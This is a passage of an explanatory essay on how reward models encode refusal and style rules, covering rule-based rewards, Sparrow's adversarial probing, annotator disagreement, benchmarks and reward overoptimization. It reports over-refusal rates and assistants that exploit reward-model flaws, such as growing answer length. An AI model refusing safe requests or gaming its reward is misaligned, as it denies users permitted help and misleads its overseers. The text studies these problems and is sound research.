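To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that called for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a reply with the forbidden content. The written rules determine their order, so nobody had to compare them. The weights then minimize a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of replies:

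loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

Suppose the helpfulness model gives bomb instructions 2.0 points and a polite refusal 0.5. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose the rules then assign a weight of 1 to "states an inability to comply" and −2 to "contains disallowed content". The grader gives the refusal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, respectively, so the rules add 0.96 points to its score. It gives the instructions 0.02 and 0.97, so the rules subtract 1.92. The totals are 1.46 for the refusal and 0.08 for the instructions. The gap of 1.38 exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss is zero.

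The hinge loss stops rewarding a wider gap once the better reply leads by one point, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling slightly as the gap grows. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the rules should affect the total reward no more than necessary, so that the ordinary reward model can still judge qualities such as writing style. OpenAI wrote that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

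People labelled only 518 replies for this system, and the researchers used those labels to improve the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each response type were enough.

One large advantage of the method over comparisons is that an automatic label specifies the right response type for each training prompt, which determines the features and weights that apply. The reward function doesn't have to learn from examples that stealing a base in baseball is harmless. If a prompt about it is labeled correctly, a refusal immediately lowers the reward.

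The rule was harder to enforce when the model should answer than when it should refuse. The largest grader was right 98.3% of the time about whether a reply stated an inability to comply, but only 82.9% of the time about whether it was complete and accurate, its worst result on any proposition. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 32.7% of comparisons on safe prompts, compared with 5.2% on prompts that required a hard refusal. With the largest grader, these error rates fell to 1.5% and 0.3%.

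### What remained after the repair

Mu and colleagues compared three assistants of about GPT-4's size. One was trained on only helpfulness data, another also on the corrected human safety data, and the third with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team judged the replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. The last column gives automated results on XSTest, a public collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

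| Training | Safe prompts answered | Replies without disallowed content | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| Human safety data | 84.7% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 99.5% |

The assistant trained on human safety data still refused 15.3% of the safe prompts, about five times as many as the one trained with rules. But it never produced disallowed content, and the 2.7-point difference in safety understates that advantage because the safety percentage covers all replies, most of them to safe prompts. If every disallowed reply came from the 70 or so prompts that called for a refusal, the assistant trained with rules produced disallowed content for about one in seven of them. A company that considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human data.

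The XSTest results suggest that safe prompts with alarming words are easier to handle correctly than other safe prompts near the refusal boundary. At a refusal rate of 4.5%, the assistant trained on human data would have refused about nine of the 198 XSTest prompts in the human evaluation. The other 30 or more refusals must then have come from fewer than 90 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged safe, a refusal rate of around 40%. The rate for the assistant trained with rules was about 10%. These are rough estimates because the two tests used separate samples of replies.

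It is unclear why the corrected data still left so much over-refusal. The inserted refusals came from a short list, so the reward model may have learned to penalize those wordings. The labels may also have contributed. Annotators chose another response type for 15% of the prompts that the automatic labels marked as safe, and they classed fewer prompts as safe overall. Some of the difference between the two assistants may therefore exist because the annotators read the policy more cautiously, rather than because of a failure to learn from their labels.

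Judgments of harm are unstable in other datasets too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of whether content was harmful on 18.6% of prompts. A reward model can't learn a sharp boundary from labels that depend this much on who supplied them.

The two assistants also differed in their training before reinforcement learning, not only in their rewards. One imitated example replies from annotators, and the other imitated example replies from a language model. The results therefore reflect each whole training procedure and can't isolate the reward model's contribution.

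### Refusal style with few labels

A smaller experiment separates style from the boundary more clearly. Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 replies, to match the number that people had labelled for the rule-based system. The full set was 45 times as large, with about 23,500 replies at four per prompt. These runs used medium-sized assistants, which took about 0.5% as much computing power to train as the large ones. The figures show the share of prompts calling for a hard refusal that received one in the ideal style.

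| Training | Ideal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.0% |
| Full human safety data | 93.8% |
| 518 human-labelled replies | 1.2% |
| Rule-based rewards with example refusals | 76.7% |
| Rule-based rewards without example refusals | 61.7% |
| Example refusals without rule-based rewards | 0.0% |

Ordinary comparisons taught the style better than the rules did when all the data was used, but they taught almost none of it with 518 replies. An annotator can check for a short apology at a glance, so this is good evidence that even such a rule can go unlearned simply because examples are rare.

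The reward model trained on 518 replies probably gave the ideal style too little weight. The cut also removed most of the example refusals, but the last two rows make it unlikely that their absence was the cause. After imitating the example refusals, an assistant used the ideal style 56.2% of the time, but reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone reduced this to zero. The rule-based reward raised it from zero to 61.7% without any examples. The reward therefore seems to affect style more than imitating examples does.

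However, the measure is strict. A single flaw, such as offering other help after the apology, disqualifies a refusal, so an assistant could follow most of the style rules and still score near zero. The result also looks worse than Zhang and colleagues' finding that about a hundred pairs can create a preference for lists, but their pairs differed only in format. The replies here differed in many ways at once, and most were not refusals of the kind the style rule covers.

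The extra data taught the assistant how to word a refusal but barely improved its judgment of when to refuse. Two column headings in the published results appear to be swapped, judging by the accompanying text. With the headings corrected, the assistant with 518 labelled replies answered 71.5% of safe prompts, the one with the full data answered 75.3%, and the one trained only for helpfulness answered 95.6%. A few hundred labelled replies were thus enough to make the assistant refuse more often, and 45 times as many did little to reduce its refusals of safe prompts.

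Style rules can also fail because the guideline is incomplete. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured replies to self-harm prompts that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. The reward model would have learned this preference as readily as an intended one. Models also still commonly lecture users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 replies from language models and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

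### Reward models that favour compliance

Reward models trained on ordinary users' preferences tend to err in the other direction, because users normally want what they ask for and a refusal doesn't provide it. Movva and colleagues measured a 31-point penalty for refusing on LMArena. If that penalty is centred on an even split, a refusal wins about 35% of the time, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of −0.64 between refusing and answering.

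In their work on memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues tested how reward models handle the exceptions, using propositions and grading prompts from OpenAI's study to label the answers. The models did much better on pairs where only the winning answer complied with the request, whether or not they had trained on those pairs, and substantially worse on pairs where only the winning answer refused.

In PRISM, winning answers with other signs of reluctance, such as disclaimers, were also associated with stronger memorization. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models generalize naturally to compliance but have to memorize refusals, as they did short winning answers. In Community Alignment, pairs that differed in this way were too rare for reliable estimates. Like the study's other results, these are associations.

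These reward models and OpenAI's first one failed in opposite ways for the same reason. Refusals usually won comparisons in OpenAI's data and usually lost them in PRISM. Each model learned the majority pattern in its data as the default, and needed the exceptions to learn where that pattern stops applying.

The balance also depends on who supplies the labels. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) cites Pasch (2025), which found that language models acting as judges are more likely than people to prefer refusals of sensitive prompts. A company that replaced its human annotators with an AI judge could therefore change the default without changing its guideline.

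An average over a dataset can hide where a refusal rule applies. Oprea and Bâra found that refusal did little to distinguish winning answers from losing ones in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and concluded that it introduces no strong bias. But the average effect would also be near zero if refusals usually won on harmful requests and usually lost on harmless ones, as they should under a refusal rule. Checking whether the data contain the rule requires separate counts for harmful and harmless requests.

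### Testing reward models on refusals

Most studies of over-refusal test assistants, whose behaviour depends on example replies and reinforcement learning as well as on the reward model. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) scored replies with five public reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Each query had five replies: a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without usable details) and full compliance. The researchers presented each query alone, with a harmless motive, and with a malicious one.

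On 45 queries that looked harmless, such as a request for classic jokes, most of the reward models preferred full or partial compliance when the user was writing a coffee-table book and refusals when the user wanted to offend people. So these models could recognize a forbidden category when users stated their intent, which real users seldom do.

The reward models disagreed on how to respond to 440 queries that sounded harmful. Two models, from the QRM and Tulu families, ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Assistants trained on these scores could develop very different refusal habits. Zheng and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that developers don't train reward models consistently.

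Reward models often scored partial compliance lowest among the ways of refusing, although the study's 480 human participants preferred it. A direct refusal lost more than twice as much goodwill as partial compliance did. However, the participants' preferences are a poor standard for a refusal rule, because they liked full compliance best even when playing a user with malicious motives. Their preferences show how a refusal could be less irritating, but not which requests the assistant should refuse.

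General benchmarks may miss the problem. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, discards any safety item if one of its responses contains a standard refusal phrase. That may suit its purpose, but a reward model that preferred to refuse every safe request could still do well on the remaining items.

Some developers now add a separate signal against over-refusal. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores to get the reward, one from a general reward model and one from an AI judge that discourages refusals. The judge's instructions distinguish five degrees of refusal, from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user and rejects even safe related requests. With this scale, the judge can penalize a hedged half-answer that contains no apology. Someone must first sort the prompts into harmless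 and harmful ones, which is the difficult part for the novelist's request.

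## Rare rules and rules that need judgment

If an assistant ignores a rule because the reward model saw too few examples of it, the company training the assistant can collect more. If annotators disagreed about what the rule requires, the company should rewrite the rule or train the annotators better. To choose between these remedies, the company needs to know how many labels each rule had, how often annotators agreed on them, and whether the trained assistant follows the rule.

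DeepMind published much of this for Sparrow, an assistant that uses web searches to answer factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and describe how in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

### Probing one rule at a time

Sparrow's guideline had 23 rules. Some forbade harmful language such as threats, insults and stereotypes, and others forbade the assistant from claiming to have a body, feelings or a life history. A third group dealt with misinformation and included bans on medical, legal and financial advice. The rest covered basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The researchers kept each rule short enough to understand on its own, because annotators worked with one rule at a time.

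Ordinary conversations seldom test a rule about threats, so DeepMind used adversarial probing. An annotator sees one rule, tries to get the assistant to break it, and then records whether it did. Developers can therefore collect as many examples as they are willing to for a rule that users rarely trigger. The method also directs annotators to problems they would otherwise overlook. When the researchers asked one group to provoke any kind of harm and another to provoke violations of a named rule, the second group got the assistant to break that rule more often. The difference was especially large for financial advice, although the first group's instructions had listed it as an example.

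DeepMind collected about 27,500 ratings of whether a conversation broke a particular rule and used them to train a rule-conditioned reward model. This model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. DeepMind trained a separate preference model on ordinary comparisons, and rewarded Sparrow during training for scoring well on both models.

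This setup removes two of the obstacles described so far. Annotators judged each rule directly, so the model didn't have to infer the rule from which answer won. The situations that test a rule also didn't have to be common in users' prompts. If the model still failed to learn a rule, either there was too little targeted data or the failure had another cause.

### Five rules that did not improve

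DeepMind's final evaluation used the same kind of probing on 18 of the rules. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations, less often than the baselines. It improved on most rules but not on five: stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (statements that subtly express bias against a marginalized group).

Glaese and colleagues suggest that a lack of data was one cause. To protect annotators' well-being, they strictly limited how much data they collected about harmful subjects, and they say that all five rules concern such subjects. Their published counts support this only in part. Seven of the 13 rules that are not on the list of failures had fewer ratings than either medical advice (1,168) or legal advice (1,022). Ranked from most ratings to fewest, the five failures come 7th, 8th, 12th, 14th and 17th out of 18. Five rules drawn at random would rank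 at least this low about one time in six.

The number of ratings may be the wrong measure, however. A model that has to recognize violations needs to see violations, and some rules were much harder to provoke than others. Multiplying the ratings by the share that recorded a violation gives a rough count:

| Rule | Ratings | Share with a violation | Violations (approx.) | Among the five failures |
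|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | 80 | Yes |
| Financial advice | 1,013 | 16% | 160 | No |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Threats | 517 | 9% | 50 | No |
| Insults | 562 | 14% | 80 | Yes |
| Identity attacks | 547 | 15% | 80 | No |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | 80 | Yes |
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 220 | Yes |

By this count the five failures rank somewhat lower, and a ranking that low would occur by chance about one time in 13. The legal and financial rules both ban specific advice while allowing general questions, and they had nearly the same number of ratings, but the financial rule had twice as many violations to learn from. Only the legal rule failed, as one would expect if a scarcity of violations was the cause.

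The rules on microaggressions and threats suggest a different cause. They had almost the same number of ratings and violations, yet only the microaggression rule failed. An annotator can usually recognize a threat from its wording, but a microaggression depends on who the statement is about and how they would take it. Glaese and colleagues measured annotator agreement on each rule and give microaggressions as an example of a subtle rule with low agreement.

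Neither rarity nor the need for judgment explains the other cases well. The rules on insults and identity attacks had similar amounts of data, but only the rule on insults failed, and it isn't obvious that an insult is harder to recognize than a hateful comment about someone's origin. The rule on medical advice also failed, even though it had more violations to learn from than the rule on financial advice.

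The published results therefore can't separate the effect of scarcity from that of disagreement. The rule on microaggressions had both problems, partly by design, because the limits on data collection applied to harmful language, which many of the subtle rules cover. Eighteen rules are also too few to estimate both effects at once. And a rule that the baselines seldom broke had little room for improvement, whatever its data was like.

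### Rules that lose to preferences

Glaese and colleagues offer two more explanations, both of which could hold even if the rule model was right. First, Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support an answer to a medical or financial question, or even a stereotype, because the researchers did not block forums. Annotators liked answers with evidence, so the preference model scored such answers higher. Second, many of the annotators who compared answers had never worked on the rule tasks, and may have chosen answers without knowing that they broke a rule.

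The formula that selected Sparrow's final answers made it easy for a small preference to outweigh a rule. Sparrow wrote eight candidate answers and returned the one with the highest value of

preference factor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where pᵢ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule i. The preference factor lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half for an answer with an average preference score. Suppose the rule model is 90% sure that an answer breaks the rule on medical advice and certain that it follows the other 22 rules. The second factor is then 0.1^(1/23), or 0.90. An answer that breaks no rule and has an average preference score gets 0.50 in total. The medical answer beats it if its preference score is just 0.21 above average, which corresponds to annotators preferring it about 55% of the time.

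Averaging over many rules therefore weakens each one, even if the model has learned all of them perfectly. Neither more ratings of medical advice nor clearer instructions would have fixed this.

### Specific rules and a general rule

DeepMind also tested whether splitting a guideline into specific rules makes it easier to judge. Annotators held 1,078 conversations with a version of the assistant not yet trained on the rules. In about half, they tried to get the assistant to break a specific rule about harm, and in the rest, a single general rule against harmful statements. Two annotators then independently checked each conversation against every rule.

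The researchers measured inter-annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.37 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule and 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59) for whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules. If annotators marked a fifth of conversations as harmful, two people assigning labels at random at that rate would disagree on 32% of all conversations. Two annotators would disagree on about 20% with an alpha of 0.37 and about 15% with an alpha of 0.53.

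Specific rules therefore helped, but annotators still disagreed a good deal. The higher figure measures agreement on whether a conversation broke any rule, so agreement on each rule may have been lower. If one annotator marked a remark as an insult and another marked it as a stereotype, they disagreed about both rules but agreed that the conversation broke one. When annotators picked the best of three answers in a separate task, alpha was 0.44.

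A general rule is still useful because it can catch problems the specific rules miss. At least 19 of the conversations aimed at harm in general revealed problems that no specific rule covered, such as giving out dangerous information.

The researchers next compared two classifiers, using the 538 conversations that had targeted specific rules. One was a rule-conditioned model like Sparrow's. It estimated the probability of a violation separately for each rule, and the highest estimate was used as its score for the whole conversation. The other was not given the rules and was trained only to predict whether a conversation had broken any of them. The researchers trained both on 70% of the conversations, or on half of that, and tested them on the remaining 30%.

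They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen conversation with a violation than to a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training conversations | Rule-conditioned model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| About 377 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| About 188 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

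The rule-conditioned model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Several features of the experiment help explain why so few conversations were enough. Annotators had provoked violations, so violations were far more common than in ordinary use. Each conversation supplied a separate label for every rule, while the general classifier got one label per conversation. The rule-conditioned model also started from a large language model and received each rule in words, so it didn't need to learn from examples what a threat is.

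The test was also fairly easy, since a model only had to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. A classifier could do this well and still miss nearly all microaggressions. The rule-conditioned model also output "yes" or "no" in response to a written question, which makes good use of what a language model has already learned, while the general model had a newly added output layer. Some of the general model's disadvantage may come from that layer rather than from the lack of rules. The test set had only about 160 conversations. If a third of them contained violations, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04.

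### How annotators settle conflicts

Annotators can disagree even when every rule is clear, because a guideline rarely specifies which rule takes priority when two conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare the freedom this leaves annotators to the discretion of judges, who also apply broad principles to particular cases. They measured how annotators used that freedom in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

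They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project that collected principles from the public. For every pair of answers in the test data, they used GPT-4o to label which answer followed each principle better, or that neither did. A pair counts as a consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, as a conflict if two principles favour different answers, and as indifferent if no principle favours either.

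Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs. To find out how annotators had resolved them, Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a priority weight and fitted the weights so that

P(annotator sides with principle c over principle d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with principles in place of answers. If annotators side with "reject cruelty" in 80% of its conflicts with "be helpful", those conflicts alone would put its weight 1.39 higher than that of "be helpful". In HH-RLHF, no principle won every conflict, but annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and low priority to being helpful and obedient.

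Reward models trained on these labels learned priorities similar to the annotators'. On HH-RLHF, a model built on Llama 3 ordered 14.3% (± 4.8) of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators, and one built on Mistral 20.5% (± 5.8). On PKU-SafeRLHF, both figures were about 16%. For comparison, PKU's annotators had also labelled which answer was more helpful and which was safer, and the priorities in those labels differed from those in their overall preferences by 25.6% and 32.1%. Weighing one principle against another takes a lot of judgment, but a reward model can apparently learn how annotators usually do it if the data has enough conflicts between principles.

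In consensus pairs, human annotators chose the answer that the principles opposed 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotators had never seen the 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles, and the researchers acknowledge that judging even one principle takes discretion.

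The reward models went against the consensus nearly as often as the annotators did, in about 22% of cases in HH-RLHF and 13% in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the annotators had made random errors, a reward model could not have predicted them and should have agreed with the consensus much more often. More likely, many of the annotators' choices against the consensus followed a pattern that the reward models learned. If so, a rule that annotators systematically misread could give the reward model a clear but wrong training signal.

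The priorities did not carry over to language models trained against these reward models. When asked which of two answers was better, the trained models ordered between 44% and 71% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators, and they were no closer to the annotators than before training. But such questions don't show how the models write their own answers.

### A few features carry most of the signal

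Researchers can also examine the same datasets without a list of principles. Movva and colleagues found that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. An earlier version of that work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at 5 to 10 in each of six datasets. One example is whether an answer has several paragraphs with headers.

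In a guideline as long as Sparrow's, the remaining signal would be spread over more than a dozen rules. A reward model might still learn some of them, but it could predict most of the predictable labels without learning any of these rules.

A reward model may not use a feature even if it is easy to check. Oprea and Bâra trained ten language models as reward models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74. Adding four inputs (the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt, whether it was a refusal, and a toxicity score) raised the best AUC to 0.84. The length and refusals were already in the text, so the models had probably not made full use of them.

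### What benchmarks find difficult

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI judges on 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users. For most prompts, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the range of scores among the 21 strongest models for five of the six categories. It omits the sixth because that category is scored differently.

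| Category | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety | 88.1–96.9% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 80.5–98.4% |
| Factuality | 67.4–87.2% |
| Math | 61.7–89.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 35.0–66.3% |

A rule can be easy to check and still be hard for a reward model to learn. In tests of precise instruction following, prompts contain constraints such as "Answer without the letter u", and a short program decides whether an answer complies. No annotator can reasonably disagree with the result, yet the best reward model in mid-2025 got a third of the items wrong.

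Rarity is a plausible reason. Few comparisons in ordinary preference data depend on whether an answer avoids a particular letter, and learning that constraint helps little with others, such as a limit on the number of sentences. The researchers also checked that meeting the constraint hadn't made the good answer worse in other ways, so no obvious flaw indicates the right choice. And as with rhyme, a language model has no direct access to single letters, so a rule that is easy for a program or a person to check can be hard for a reward model.

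The high safety scores also need some qualification. Malik and colleagues were conservative about including requests where users might disagree about what an assistant should do, which excludes many of the cases that need the most judgment. Each item has one refusal and three answers that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score close to 100%, even though it would also favor refusing harmless requests, such as explaining how to steal a base in baseball.

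*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models score answers on content when style favors the worse one. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which used the benchmark to study bias in reward models, each pair began as two detailed answers with Markdown formatting. A language model then rewrote each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing each style of the better answer with each style of the worse one gives nine versions of a pair. In the three hard versions, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

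The strongest model in 2024 was right 70.1% of the time on average, but only 46.6% of the time on the hard versions, where guessing would give 50%. It must have averaged about 82% on the rest. The reward models did worst on math and code. A mistake in a calculation or a program may be a single character. Running the program would expose it, but a reward model normally has only the text. Annotators would agree on these cases if they had time to check them, so the difficulty is in checking the answers rather than in conflicting values.

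### Preferences that survive paraphrase

However, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that reward models respond to more than style. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from users, each with a rubric of about five points the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric and the second kind about 1.5, but they rated both above 4 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness.

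The reward models didn't see the rubrics or anything about the users. They chose the answer that followed the rubric 48.5% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the model and the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute the better results to overlap between what these users wanted and what people generally want. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most readers would probably find helpful too.

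Ma and colleagues tested whether the reward models relied on style by having another language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across six reward models. Answers that followed a rubric also shared 60% to 80% more of their vocabulary with it than other answers did, whereas the two answers in a pair closely resembled each other. The researchers conclude that the preferences depend on meaning.

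The paraphrase test shows that the reward models were not just recognizing stock phrases. It is weaker evidence that they were not relying on length and organization, which a paraphrase probably preserves. Classifiers that used only features such as sentence length and the frequency of common function words reached 61% to 65% accuracy, about the same as some of the reward models, although the classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers. The answers that avoided the rubric were also rated slightly less helpful, by about half a point, which could explain some of the reward models' success. For three of the six models, accuracy on the original answers differs by five or six points between the paraphrase test and the main results, with no explanation.

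Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time without the rubrics, and 98% to 99% of the time with both the rubric and the user's history. This was close to a best case, because it had also written the answers from those rubrics. Still, the result suggests that the models could often evaluate the answers well enough and lacked only the criteria. The same may be true of a reward model that has failed to learn the pharmacist rule.

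### What average accuracy hides

On RewardBench 2, the reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7% overall but scored only 37.2% on precise instruction following. It averaged 84.6% on the other five categories. This weakness is visible only because Malik and colleagues gave precise instruction following its own category and weighted all six equally, whereas most guideline rules have no category of their own.

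Suppose a company tests two reward models on 10,000 comparisons, including 20 in which the two responses differ on the pharmacist rule. Both models rank 7,482 of the other 9,980 pairs correctly. One has learned the rule and gets 18 of the 20 right. The other has it backwards and gets 2 right.

| | Learned the rule | Has it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 20 pharmacist pairs | 90% | 10% |
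| Correct on all 10,000 pairs | 75.00% | 74.84% |

The standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.43 points, so a difference of 0.16 points would go unnoticed. The company could find the fault by scoring the 20 pairs separately.

A separate score is less helpful for the brevity rule, because the test labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Suppose annotators misjudge a quarter of the pairs, always by mistaking padding for thoroughness. A reward model that applied the rule correctly would agree with only 75% of their labels, while one that copied their mistake could agree with all of them. The company would then choose the wrong model, and a larger test would only make it more confident in that choice. To avoid this, the people who wrote the guideline would have to label the test pairs themselves. For the grief rule, even they might disagree with one another.

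## What optimization does to weakly encoded rules

A reward model can learn a rule but give it too little weight. The brevity rule got about half its intended weight when annotators misjudged a quarter of the comparisons, and a rule with only 20 informative comparisons can easily end up with a weight near zero. Such a rule is weakly encoded, meaning that breaking it lowers an answer's score, but by far less than intended.

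Training can make violations of a weakly encoded rule more common even though the reward model penalizes them. This is because training responds to the whole score, and answers that break the rule may gain more points for something else than they lose for the violation.

### When the penalty is too small

Under a KL penalty with price β, as described earlier, training ideally makes an answer's new probability π(y) proportional to its old probability π₀(y) multiplied by e^(score/β):

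π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The larger 1/β is, the harder training pushes toward high scores.

Suppose the fictional company forbids recommending products by brand name. Longer answers have more room to break this rule. Half of the starting assistant's answers are long, and 10% of the long ones and 2% of the short ones name a brand, so 6% of all answers break the rule. The reward model gives 2 points for length and takes off 0.2 for a violation, although the guideline's importance for the rule would justify taking off 3. With 1/β = 1, training changes the four kinds of answer as follows:

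| Answer | Share before | Score | e^score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, breaks the rule | 5% | 1.8 | 6.05 | 7.3% |
| Long, follows it | 45% | 2.0 | 7.39 | 80.6% |
| Short, breaks the rule | 1% | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.2% |
| Short, follows it | 49% | 0 | 1 | 11.9% |

The overall violation rate rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though the penalty lowers it from 10% to 8.3% among long answers and from 2% to 1.6% among short ones. The increase comes from long answers, which break the rule much more often and grow from 50% to 88% of all answers.

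The size of the penalty and the strength of the optimization both matter:

| Penalty for a violation | Before training | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 2 | 1/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.03% | Below 0.01% |

Without a penalty, the violation rate rises toward 10%, the rate among long answers, because training makes nearly every answer long. With a penalty of 3, a long answer that breaks the rule scores −1, which is lower than the score of a short answer that follows the rule, so violations almost disappear.

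With the weak penalty, the violation rate peaks near 1/β = 1, then falls, returning to 6% at about 1/β = 2.75. It falls because 98% of the answers are already long by 1/β = 2, which leaves little more to gain from length. The 0.2-point penalty is then the main remaining difference between answers, and stronger optimization magnifies it.

A little optimization makes answers that break a rule more common whenever they score higher on average than answers that follow it. In the starting assistant, 83% of the answers that break the rule are long, compared with 48% of those that follow it. Answers that break the rule therefore get 0.71 points more for length on average and lose only 0.2 for the violation, so violations increase at first. The penalty would have to exceed 0.71 points to prevent this.

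The later fall in the violation rate depends on the example's artificial assumption that length has only two values. Real answers can usually get longer. Suppose the points for length follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of answer, and answers that break the rule again average 0.71 points more. Optimization then multiplies the odds of a violation by e^(0.51/β), since 0.71 − 0.2 = 0.51. The violation rate is 9.6% at 1/β = 1, 15% at 2 and 45% at 5, and it keeps rising as 1/β increases. Real answers will lie between these two cases, because no answer can be unlimited in length and reward models often stop adding points for length at some point.

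Length bias would reward answers that follow the pharmacist rule, because answers with the extra sentence tend to be longer. Optimization could therefore make an assistant mention pharmacists more often even if the reward model had learned nothing about them. How often the assistant follows a weakly encoded rule after optimization depends partly on which other features accompany it in the assistant's own answers, and a company cannot determine this from the guideline or the rule's weight.

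### Curves that rise and fall

In the example, the true importance of each feature was known. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up a similar situation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human annotators. This "gold" model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized an assistant against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure whether the answers were really getting better without human annotators.

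The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with a formula for each method of optimization, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting assistant:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast answers improve at first and b how fast the benefit wears off. In best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

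The researchers tested the first formula by fitting it to selections from up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.43 nats for the best of three answers. In the brand-name example, optimization at 1/β = 1 moved the assistant less than that, only 0.33 nats, so a weak penalty fails under very little optimization.

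The value of b fell smoothly as reward models got larger, so the assistant could move further before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The 2,000 threshold is for learning the gold model's preferences as a whole and can't be applied to a single rule.

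The size of the assistant mattered less. An assistant with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

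Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. In their example, a reward model learns from moderately long answers that longer is better, then applies this to answers that are already too long. In other experiments, they had seen optimized assistants write very long answers.

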